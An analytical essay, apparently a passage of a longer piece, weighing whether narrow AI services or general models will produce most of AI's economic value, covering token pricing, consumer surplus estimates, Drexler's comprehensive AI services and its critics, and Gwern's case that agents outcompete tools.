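# Can narrow AI systems capture most of AI's economic value?

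## What counts as narrow AI and what counts as economic value

A narrow AI system performs one task or a closely related family of tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A general model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, learns from broad data and will attempt most tasks that a person can express in text, code or images. Researchers, companies and policy writers disagree about which kind will produce most of the economic value that people expect from AI. The answer matters for safety as well as for business, because many worries about advanced AI concern general systems in particular. If narrow systems could deliver most of the value, a society would give up little by going without general ones; otherwise, companies and governments would have a strong reason to build general systems even at considerable risk.

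Some of the disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using "narrow" and "value" in different senses.

### Training, inference and tokens

An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a body of data. Inference is running the trained model on an input, such as a question, a protein or an advertisement. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so an expensive training run can make sense if enough people use the model. Fine-tuning is additional, usually much shorter, training on examples from one domain, such as a bank's past complaints.

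Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens. *Models & Pricing*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explains that a token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and gives the usual rule that customers pay for both input and output tokens. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models currently on sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours, and double that at peak. At those rates, a million summaries that each turn 3,000 tokens of text into 500 would cost $44,000 with the Anthropic model and $750 with DeepSeek's, or $1,500 at peak. The comparison is rough because a model that writes out long reasoning before its answer uses more output tokens for the same job.

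### Four properties behind the word "narrow"

People who call a system narrow may mean that its training data is narrow, that it can do only a small range of tasks, that it is small or cheap, or that it has little autonomy. A system has little autonomy if it does not take long sequences of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, names chess engines, recommendation engines, protein folders and the perception software of driverless cars as typical narrow systems. These have little in common beyond their small range of tasks. The table gives five examples, the last of which is an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt.

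| System | Training data | Range of tasks | Size and price | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein sequences and structures | Predicting structures | Far smaller than a frontier model | Very low: returns a prediction |
| Driverless car | Mostly driving data | Driving, often within a set area | Software must run on the car's own computers; the vehicle adds to the cost | High: acts from moment to moment with no driver |
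| Meta's advertisement-ranking model | Advertisements and users' behaviour | Predicting who will respond to which advertisement | About a trillion parameters; costly to train and run | Low: scores advertisements on request |
| Fine-tuned small language model | Broad text, then examples from one domain | One in practice, many in principle | Under about 10 billion parameters; cheap | Low, unless other software lets it act repeatedly |
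| DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight general model | Broad text and code | Most tasks in text or code | 284 billion parameters; well under a dollar per million tokens | Moderate to high: can work as an agent |

The dispute over economic value depends on the range of tasks a system can do, and size is a poor guide to that range. Advertising is the clearest example. Meta (2026) describes a model that chooses advertisements on Instagram, has on the order of a trillion parameters, and does about as much computation per token as a leading language model, but has to answer in roughly a tenth of a second. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes a related system that learns from the content of advertisements and how users responded to them. It trains on several thousand of the newest graphics processors, and Meta quadrupled its training computation within twelve months. Neither model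 can draft a letter, yet a regulator who used computing power as a test for generality would classify both as general.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the reverse case, a cheap model with a wide range of uses. Doubleword, a company that sells access to the model, recommends it in *DeepSeek V4 Flash* for chat, analysing long documents and agent work, in which a model carries out a sequence of actions with little direction. A July 2026 version solved 82.7 percent of the problems in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The same version scored only 31.1 percent on a test that simulates banking tasks, so its abilities are uneven, but it was not designed for a single trade.

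Its low price comes partly from using only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Yann LeCun, classes this kind of internal routing as specialisation. That may be right about how the model works internally, but the customer still gets one model that will attempt almost anything.

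Falling prices and a shift towards cheaper models tell us little about demand for narrow systems, because cheaper models can still be general. A company that moves its summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 to DeepSeek's cheap model cuts its bill by more than 95 percent but still uses a general model. OpenAI also sells cheap general models. In July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

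Small language models can also be hard to classify as narrow or general. One with a few billion parameters, trained on broad text, will still produce a poem, a contract summary or a short program, though the results will be worse than a large model's, and much worse on hard tasks. A bank might fine-tune such a model to sort complaints well and then use it for nothing else. The model would then be narrow in use, even though it began as a general model.

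Autonomy also varies separately. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the term "AI service" for a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong. An agent, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. A general model that translates one letter and stops fits the definition of a service as well as AlphaFold does. A driverless car has a single task but acts in traffic with no one at the wheel. Limits on what a system can do and limits on how long it acts alone are therefore different safeguards, and a system can have either without the other.

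### Four measures of value

AI companies' revenue is the easiest figure to find. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Companies also quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over twelve months and is less reliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion at the end of October, although four quarters at $17 billion would total $68 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion, and the $20 billion correction was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter.

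Measuring value by sellers' revenue also favours general models, because it leaves out narrow models that companies use themselves. Anthropic sells its model directly, while Meta keeps its ranking models and sells advertising. Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter was $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That is nearly four times Anthropic's total for the quarter, but none of it appears in a tally of AI sales. Counting all of it as income from narrow AI would also be wrong, because advertisers would pay Meta something for its audience even if its software ranked advertisements badly.

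How much economic value to credit to the AI depends on what it is compared with. Meta reports that the new ranking model raised conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) by 3 percent among the users it targeted. If that gain applied to all of Meta's advertising revenue, a generous assumption, it would be worth a little under $2 billion a quarter. But that is only the gain over Meta's previous ranking software. Meta gives no figure for the gain over having no ranking software, which would be much larger.

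Buyers' savings are a second measure. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 on tokens for work that used to cost it $50,000. The seller receives $10,000 and the firm saves $40,000, which won't appear in any AI company's accounts. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats such gains to firms, including those from cheaper information processing or better forecasts, separately from gains to consumers. If competition later forces the firm to cut its prices, some of the $40,000 passes to its customers, and adding the two gains without adjusting for this counts the same money twice.

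Revenue misses still more where users pay nothing, as most users of chatbots do. Economists measure the benefit to them as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for the United States with a survey of about 1,900 adult users in March 2026. They asked each person whether he or she would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in return for a sum of money, which they drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value of a month's access:

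$124.50 a month × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year.

The median was about $11, so the half of users who value the tools more must account for over 95 percent of that total. Respondents didn't actually have to give up their chatbots, and answers to hypothetical offers can be unreliable. The total may also be too low, because 12 percent of people refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. A later survey in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The total had risen since March because there were more users, though the average valuation fell slightly.

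Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gain, and they compare their estimate with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. That comparison leaves out what businesses pay, which matters a good deal given the company figures above. As precedent for their broader point, they cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the later twentieth century.

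The survey is also limited as evidence in the dispute over narrow AI because it covers general chatbots. It largely leaves out navigation, search and recommendations, which *AI and the Economy* lists among the benefits to consumers and many of which run on narrow systems. Respondents also compared chatbots with having no such tool. Someone who had a good translation program and a good spelling checker might ask for much less to give up chatbots than someone who had neither. That smaller amount is what a society would lose by giving up general models, and the survey does not measure it.

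Growth in total output is the broadest of the four measures and the hardest to connect to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' evidence review, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy roughly equals the gain on the affected tasks multiplied by their share of output. If AI made tasks worth 5 percent of output 10 percent cheaper, the economy would gain about half a percent. An economist who expects AI to do more kinds of work will therefore get a larger estimate from the same formula.

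Erik Brynjolfsson reads recent American data more optimistically, citing a fourth quarter in which output grew at 3.7 percent while official statisticians revised job growth down by about 403,000. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Output statistics can also understate AI's value, because they use prices as a stand-in for value and a free chatbot has no price. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) rightly treats consumer surplus, income and output as different measures, and a claim about AI's "value" is hard to test unless it names the one it uses.

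### Most of what?

Whether narrow AI can capture "most" of AI's economic value depends on which total is used. Two are in common use: the value that AI produces today, and the value it would produce if it could do nearly all the work that people now do. OpenAI's charter implies the second when it defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

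Whether narrow AI captures most of AI's economic value can depend entirely on whether we count the value AI yields today or the value it could eventually yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI yields $100 of value today, $60 of it from narrow systems, and that automating nearly all work would yield $2,000. The value from narrow systems could grow fivefold, to $300, and still be only 15 percent of the larger sum. Someone who says narrow AI delivers most of the value and someone who says it delivers a small part could both be correct, because they may be using different totals.

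The larger denominator is also hard to measure. Goldfeder and colleagues object to OpenAI's definition because checking it would require testing a system against an ever-growing set of tasks. They add that some useful tasks are beyond human ability, so AI could be worth more than the wages people earn now. Some of that extra value might well go to narrow systems, which would strengthen the case for them even against the larger denominator.

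### Could they, will they, and what if they had to?

Whether narrow systems could do the work is an engineering question. The answer depends on whether someone could build a good enough dedicated system for each valuable task, regardless of whether anyone would choose to. A specialised model that beats a general one on a test is evidence that a narrow system could do that particular task.

Whether markets will choose narrow systems depends on cost and convenience as well as capability. A dedicated system has to earn enough to cover its own data collection, training and upkeep, while a general model is already on sale for cents per million tokens. A narrow system might therefore never be built for a task that comes up forty times a year, even if it could do the task. Sales figures are evidence about which systems markets choose, though people often cite them as evidence of what narrow systems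 can do.

A separate question is whether a society that banned general systems would keep most of AI's economic value, since a ban would change what developers build and the tools they use. Money and talent that now go into general models could move to narrow ones, so today's market may understate how good narrow systems would become. But developers also use large general models to make small specialised ones, and a ban that covered those large models would prevent this.

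## The case that specialised AI services are enough

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued at book length that a growing collection of AI services, rather than a single general system, could provide the benefits people expected from a superintelligent agent. He called the end point of this growth "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). He was arguing against a picture then common among AI safety researchers, in which one AI agent improves itself until it far surpasses people at everything and then pursues open-ended goals in the world.

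### From single tasks to comprehensive services

The argument starts from the claim that customers value an AI system for the work it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. They care how good and reliable the work is, and how much time, money and effort it takes to get. A customer who wants one job done doesn't care whether the same system could also do others.

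No single service needs every ability, either. Software that drives a car has to recognise pedestrians and predict what they will do, but it has no use for tax law. An economy as a whole needs a huge and changing range of abilities, so it needs some way to keep adding services. Drexler's central claim is that AI can take over this work too. He reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research. He divides the work of adding a service into interpreting a client's request, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, building and testing a system, watching how it performs, and upgrading it. Each task has a definite end, and different systems can do different tasks.

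Once some AI services can build others, the collection can spread into any area where there is demand, even though no single service can do everything. Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is in effect the same as the "G" in AGI. His position is hard to refute partly because of how he defines it. If comprehensive services include every useful service, a general agent has nothing to add. He grants that a critic can still reject the model as infeasible. The real disagreement is about whether people could assemble such a collection at a cost and quality that compete with one general system.

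The chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value" also covers less than its title suggests, since it concerns agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. A general model that answers a question and stops is not such an agent, so the chapter does not show that general models lack value.

A large collection of services needs a way to match each request to the right service. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and a broader service covers a larger region. Software can represent both requests and services as long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and choose the service whose embedding is nearest to the request's. Drexler cites an algorithm that could already find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds when he wrote,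 and that the Chinese retailer Alibaba was using to recommend products.

Some requests won't match any existing service. Drexler proposes handling them with systems that train a new service on demand, backed by broader and slower systems that do original research into how to build one. He notes that the first use of a new service incurs data and computing costs. Those costs could be a serious problem for the scheme. Suppose building a service costs $20,000 and each use saves $50. The service breaks even after 400 uses, which takes a few hours for a popular task and ten years for one that comes up forty times a year. Automating AI development would lower the cost of building services, and how comprehensive they become depends largely on how far that cost falls.

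### Limits on the task, not on the knowledge

Drexler's specialised services can have broad knowledge and be trained on broad data. His main example is translation. To translate well, a system needs to know about medicine, sport, history and why people behave as they do, so he expects developers to train translation systems on very broad collections of text. The task is still bounded, because it ends once the system has translated the text it was given.

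He points to a Google system that used one network, with 278 million parameters, to translate between twelve pairs of languages. The network was no larger than Google's model for one pair, and its translations were reasonably close in quality to the best single-pair models'. Sentences with the same meaning also produced similar internal representations in different languages, which suggests that the network had learned more than a set of bilingual dictionaries.

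In Drexler's account, the way developers train such a system keeps it on its task. If they optimise it for good translations and low computing costs, any computation spent on something else counts against it. He writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination." He leaves open how many other tasks would work as well as translation.

A general model that keeps to one bounded job counts as a service, so Drexler's argument supports an economy of bounded uses, all of which could run on the same broad model. It gives much less support for doing without broad models altogether. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for instance, asks for more than Drexler does when he proposes forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

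### What large language models changed

Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities mostly by combining separate, focused components, partly because a skill learned in one setting can fill gaps in another. Driving data rarely shows children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a driving system could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained elsewhere. He doubted that one undifferentiated system could learn conversation, driving and AI research together, since networks at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. He wrote that, at the scale of all human knowledge, it was "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean."

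OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after Drexler's 2019 report. Within about four years, people were using single models to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) identifies the report's main gap as its neglect of foundation models, which are broad models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Barnett got the impression from Drexler that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allows that Drexler may not have intended this. The report does suggest fine-tuning an existing service when a new task is similar, but it treats this as one technique among several and does not suggest that one kind of model would soon be the basis for most of the others.

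Barnett thinks Drexler's theory should be updated rather than rejected, and credits him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one unified system. That prediction has held up, but it supports the case for narrow AI less than it may seem to, because those millions of AIs could all be copies of one general model.

In his 2019 report, Drexler imagined specialised AI services running on specialised systems. When he revisited the report in July 2023, he saw one general technology providing many of those services. He now thought generality made specialisation easier, because developers can fit a broadly capable model to a single role with modest extra training or instructions alone. He had also argued that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for no gain, and he granted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

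He also now thought that general agents would be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent is worth more than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones, though the essayist Gwern Branwen has long argued that agents will be worth more than passive tools. The revised theory is more plausible than the original, but it is about how people will use AI, and it assumes that they will build on general models. The claim that specialised models are themselves better or cheaper needs separate support.

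### Do specialists make better use of limited resources?

Goldfeder and colleagues try to provide that support, starting with the No Free Lunch theorem from mathematics. The theorem is, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a program has to guess whether each of ten unseen items is labelled 0 or 1, and every pattern of labels is equally likely, any way of guessing will get five right on average. A method that does better on some patterns must do worse on others, so it outperforms other methods only if it suits the problems it actually meets.

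The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on the economy, because the jobs people pay for are not a random draw from all possible patterns. They share human languages, the physical world, arithmetic and the same sorts of customers. A method that suits this common structure could do well on all of them and fail only on patterns that nobody needs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept part of this, saying that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

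Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument from limited resources. A system with a fixed budget of energy and parameters has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training on one task may also change the parameters in ways that harm performance on another, an effect called negative transfer. They therefore expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a protein specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally. They cite AlphaFold as the model case of a team concentrating its data, design and testing on one problem.

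But tasks can also share costs. In a reply to Drexler, Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to put them in one system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every office service needs general abilities such as reading and following instructions, which cost 100 units to train, plus particular skills that cost 1 unit. Building a thousand services separately would cost far more than building one system with all the skills:

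Separate services: 1,000 × (100 + 1) = 101,000 units

One general system: 100 + (1,000 × 1) = 1,100 units

Interference between tasks would have to be severe to outweigh that difference. Developers can get most of the same saving with specialists by training the shared part once and fine-tuning a copy for each specialist, but then every specialist depends on a general model.

Drexler mentions another economy of scale. A fleet of driverless cars gathers experience in proportion to its size and spreads the cost of training over every car, so a specialised service with many users can become good and cheap. General models also benefit from scale, since they can pool users from every trade.

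Running costs favour specialised models more clearly. A general model has abilities that a particular job never uses, and its operator may pay for some of them on every request. For a service that handles billions of requests, the savings from running a smaller specialised model can cover a substantial training cost. The advantage shrinks when a general model uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time, as DeepSeek's cheap model does.

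A different objection draws on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson: methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. If one general learning method keeps outperforming the others, it might seem that one general system will too. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but reject that inference. They say that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

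Drexler had made a related distinction between learning and competence. A general learning algorithm might be able to acquire any skill, but it lacks each one until someone uses data, time and computation to train it. One method could therefore produce a thousand different models. I think this answers the simple version of the objection, but it does not show that a thousand models would be better than one. That depends on how much the tasks share and how badly they interfere with each other, which has to be measured.

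Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Both hold that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that real people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems. Neither point settles much about economic value, because employers want a system that can do the range of work people pay for, which is much smaller than everything computable.

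The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI is less narrow than their title suggests. They call it Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people do, and to do useful tasks people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Most customers would call such a system general. Ngo had made much the same point about Drexler's services, arguing that a system that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person does no longer looks like a service. The paper therefore argues for specialised performance but relies on very general learning to achieve it.

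### Performance for each unit of energy and cost

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, defend specialised models more directly. They propose small language models, many of them with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that each reach expert level in one field. Developers would train them on carefully chosen material and connect them to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them. Nvidia researchers have made a similar case for small models inside agents. Belova and colleagues call their goal "task-relevant sufficiency" and express it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

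best model = the M that maximises P(M) ÷ (E(M) + λ × C(M))

M is any candidate model. P(M) is its performance on a defined set of tasks, such as the share of questions about contracts that it answers correctly. E(M) is the energy it consumes over its lifetime, both in its one-time training and in every later use. C(M) is its economic cost. λ (lambda) is a weight that reflects the constraints on deployment, so a buyer with little money would set it high. Because E measures energy and C measures money, λ also has to convert one into the other.

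Breadth does not improve a system's score under this formula, because abilities outside the chosen field add to the energy and cost in the denominator but not to the performance in the numerator. That is reasonable for a buyer who needs only one field. A company that needs forty should divide a general model's costs among all forty before comparing it with forty specialists, but the formula omits this step.

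The use of a ratio causes a more serious problem. Suppose a small model gets a task right 80 percent of the time for 1 cent, and a large model gets it right 95 percent of the time for $1. Leaving energy aside, the small model has about 84 times as much performance per dollar. But if a correct answer is worth $100 and a wrong one is worth nothing, the average gain after costs is:

Small model: (0.80 × $100) − $0.01 = $79.99

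Large model: (0.95 × $100) − $1 = $94

The buyer should choose the large model, although the formula scores the small one much higher. If a correct answer is worth only 50 cents, the small model gains 39 cents on average and the large one loses money. The formula therefore works well for frequent, low-value tasks but poorly for valuable ones. It also has no minimum standard, so a tiny model that is usually wrong could score highest. Belova and colleagues say in their prose that a model should reach expert level in its field, and making that a minimum would help.

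Energy probably deserves less weight than the formula suggests, at least if the aim is economic value. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the value of AI work per megajoule of energy in several occupations. The estimates run from about $6 for supervisors of office staff to $45 for customer service representatives, $150 for lawyers and $1,271 for general and operations managers. Each rests on only five tasks, so the figures for single occupations are rough. But even $6 per megajoule comes to about $22 of work per kilowatt-hour (3.6 megajoules) of electricity, which usually costs well under a dollar. Energy still matters for power grids, the climate and battery-powered devices, but it wouldn't be a large part of most buyers' decisions.

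The energy comparisons are also hard to interpret. In one example from Belova and colleagues, a laptop running a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 3 joules to answer a short prompt. They compare this with a long query to DeepSeek-R1, a large general model, which used about 29 watt-hours, or more than 100,000 joules, but they warn that the two workloads are too different for a fair ratio. The same long query used only about 7 watt-hours when DeepSeek-R1 ran on Microsoft's Azure servers, so the choice of data centre alone made a fourfold difference.

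They also cite an 11.4-fold gap between the price of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the launch price of DeepSeek-R1, and use DeepSeek-V3's $5.5 million training run as evidence that competitive AI does not need enormous data centres. Both DeepSeek models are general, so these figures support the case for cheaper AI but not for specialised AI.

### Joining the services together

Many valuable jobs combine several kinds of work. Belova and colleagues imagine a company whose supply chain has broken down. One model forecasts a storm, another finds the affected shipments in the company's records, and a third works out who is liable for the delay. A fourth model, the orchestrator, divides the company's question among the other three and combines their answers.

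*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), extends this idea to a whole economy. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it, and cites Drexler as a precedent. In the paper's example, an orchestrator produces a financial analysis that none of the agents involved could complete alone. It has one agent find news and company filings, a second extract the revenue and income figures, and a third write and run code that looks for trends, and then it writes the summary.

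Tomašev and colleagues argue that frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often settle for cheaper models that are good enough. They add that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper if frontier prices fall. But a slight saving may not cover the cost of choosing, testing, connecting and maintaining a specialist. If a general model does a job for 10 cents and a specialist does it for 8, those added costs must come to less than 2 cents per job for the specialist to be cheaper overall. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to stay sparse if connecting them is expensive, and to grow quickly if common communication standards bring that cost close to zero.

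The agents in the patchwork need not be narrow, either. Tomašev and colleagues note that they may be copies of a single base model, in which case they might differ only in their tools and instructions. Part of the reason for expecting a patchwork has also weakened since they wrote. They observed that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours, but frontier agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one agent can do most of the job, a team of agents has less to add.

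Ngo doubts that many complex jobs can be split among specialised services. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the sentences. He adds that combining services to do unfamiliar work would itself take a broad understanding of the world. The designer therefore has to choose between powerful services, which are harder to make safe individually, and weak ones, which are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

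Drexler answers that coordination is one more service. In a chemicals firm, the people who handle chemistry, finance, engineering and customers can each do most of their daily work without knowing much about the others' work. Their manager needs to know how the parts fit together, but not everything the specialists know. Ngo anticipates a similar reply, in which the coordinator is also made up of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about how well such an arrangement competes with a system that has learned its own internal divisions.

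Firms are good evidence that dividing work can succeed at very large scale. But their specialists are people, and an accountant will question an invoice made out to the wrong company even if nobody listed that among her duties. A narrow system that only extracts totals from invoices would extract the total without flagging the error. The comparison with firms therefore fits general models in specialised roles (Drexler's position after 2023) better than it fits a collection of narrow systems.

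Mistakes can also build up as work passes from one service to the next. If a job has five steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, all five go right about 77 percent of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The same is true of a single agent that takes the same five steps, so this alone is not a reason to prefer a single agent. The comparison depends on whether later steps can detect and repair earlier mistakes. A single agent may have an advantage because it can look back at everything it has done. Drexler emphasises a different advantage of separate services, which is that independent systems can compete to propose answers and can criticise each other's work. Those extra checks cost money, which should be included in any comparison with a general model.

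Belova and colleagues want specialists to do nearly all the work, but they describe their orchestrator as a lightweight, general-purpose language model. If a small model can do that job well, an economy of specialists could run without large general models coordinating it. But in the supply-chain example, the orchestrator might have to detect that the legal expert's output assumes a delivery date that the logistics expert's records contradict. The more often a job requires that kind of judgement, the more breadth the orchestrator needs, and the smaller the saving from specialising everything else.

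## The case that general systems are worth more

Writers who expect general systems to produce most of AI's value make four arguments, about autonomy, scarce data, growing computing power and shared costs. Someone could accept one and reject the rest, though people often treat them as one argument. Only the arguments about data and cost are directly about how broad a system should be.

### Acting and advising

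Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could make advanced AI much safer by building it as a tool. A tool works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the answer to a person, while an agent goes on to take the action itself. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

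The claim about usefulness starts from what customers want. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and might prefer not to drive at all. A person who has to approve each action also slows the system down, and a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law limits how fast the whole process can go:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time taken by steps that do not get faster)

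Suppose a program spends 50 minutes on an insurance claim and a person then spends 10 minutes checking it. A program ten times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15, but the check now takes two-thirds of that time. Even a program that finished instantly would make the whole process only six times as fast. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a human check on each decision would be a crippling disadvantage.

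The human check may not improve the results either. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the person picked among them. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. A slow check may still be worthwhile where more is at stake than a game, such as when a wrong action could bankrupt a firm or injure a patient. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but expects the commercial pressure to continue. Developers have already moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users.

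In ordinary training, a system learns from whatever examples its developers supply. A system that can choose its own examples can learn from far fewer, because it can concentrate on what it doesn't yet know. Suppose it has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a component fails. If it tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within about a degree. If it always tests halfway between the hottest known success and the coolest known failure, it needs ten, because each test halves the remaining range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) chosen ones.

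That is a toy problem, and few real problems divide so neatly. Gwern cites possible gains of 50 percent or more over simple designs for statistical experiments, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold.

A system that acts can also produce data that nobody has. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which brought it to professional strength. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern extends the point to other choices a system could make about its own learning, such as how long to compute on a hard input or how to design its network.

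There is also a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and simply answer. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the resources each system requires, and Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

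Gwern's argument for agents doesn't depend on breadth. Of his examples, AlphaGo played only Go, and YouTube's system only recommended videos. That system began choosing recommendations for their later effects, instead of just predicting the next video a person would watch, and a researcher on the project called the change YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. An economy full of narrow agents would therefore be consistent with the argument. Autonomy probably does increase the demand for breadth in some settings, because an agent that works in an office for hours will meet situations that nobody listed in advance, but that requires a separate argument.

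The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes how much agency contributes to intelligence. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a May 2023 essay, and in the discussion that followed, Barak compares a large language model to a forklift, which supplies the lifting power for a job that someone else directs. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data, and Barak thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence. Barak estimated that prediction took 99.9 percent of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A light "adapter" on top made it a useful chatbot, and agency could be a similarly thin layer.

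But the share of computation is a poor guide to the share of value. A steering wheel is a small part of a forklift's cost, but the forklift is not much use without it. Developers also now put far more computation into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than they did in 2023, so the layer is probably thicker now. And some of the agency may already be in the predictor. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents, even though its developers had trained it only to predict text.

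Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or claim that passive tools could bring the same economic benefits. The reply is mainly about where intelligence comes from, and it does little to support the case for narrow AI, because Barak's forklift is a very large general model. If Barak is right, a society might be able to limit what AI does on its own and keep much of AI's intelligence, but it would still need models trained on an enormous range of human writing.

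### Jobs that supply too little data

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) distinguishes two ways of making a system competent. Task-based training optimises a system for each task it will do, as with the programs that mastered Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota. Generalisation-based training teaches a system skills on some tasks and relies on it to apply them to others, with little or no further training. GPT-2, for example, was trained only to predict the next word in a text, but it achieved the best results of its time on several language tests without training specific to them.

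Ngo compares task-based training to electricity, a general technology that needs a separate appliance for every use. The other approach is to reuse abilities acquired for other purposes, and people are the clearest example. Adults can run a payroll department even though neither evolution nor childhood trained them specifically for it. The two approaches are ends of a spectrum. For example, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained against itself and then faced opponents with different styles. Playing itself and playing those opponents could count as one task or as two very similar ones.

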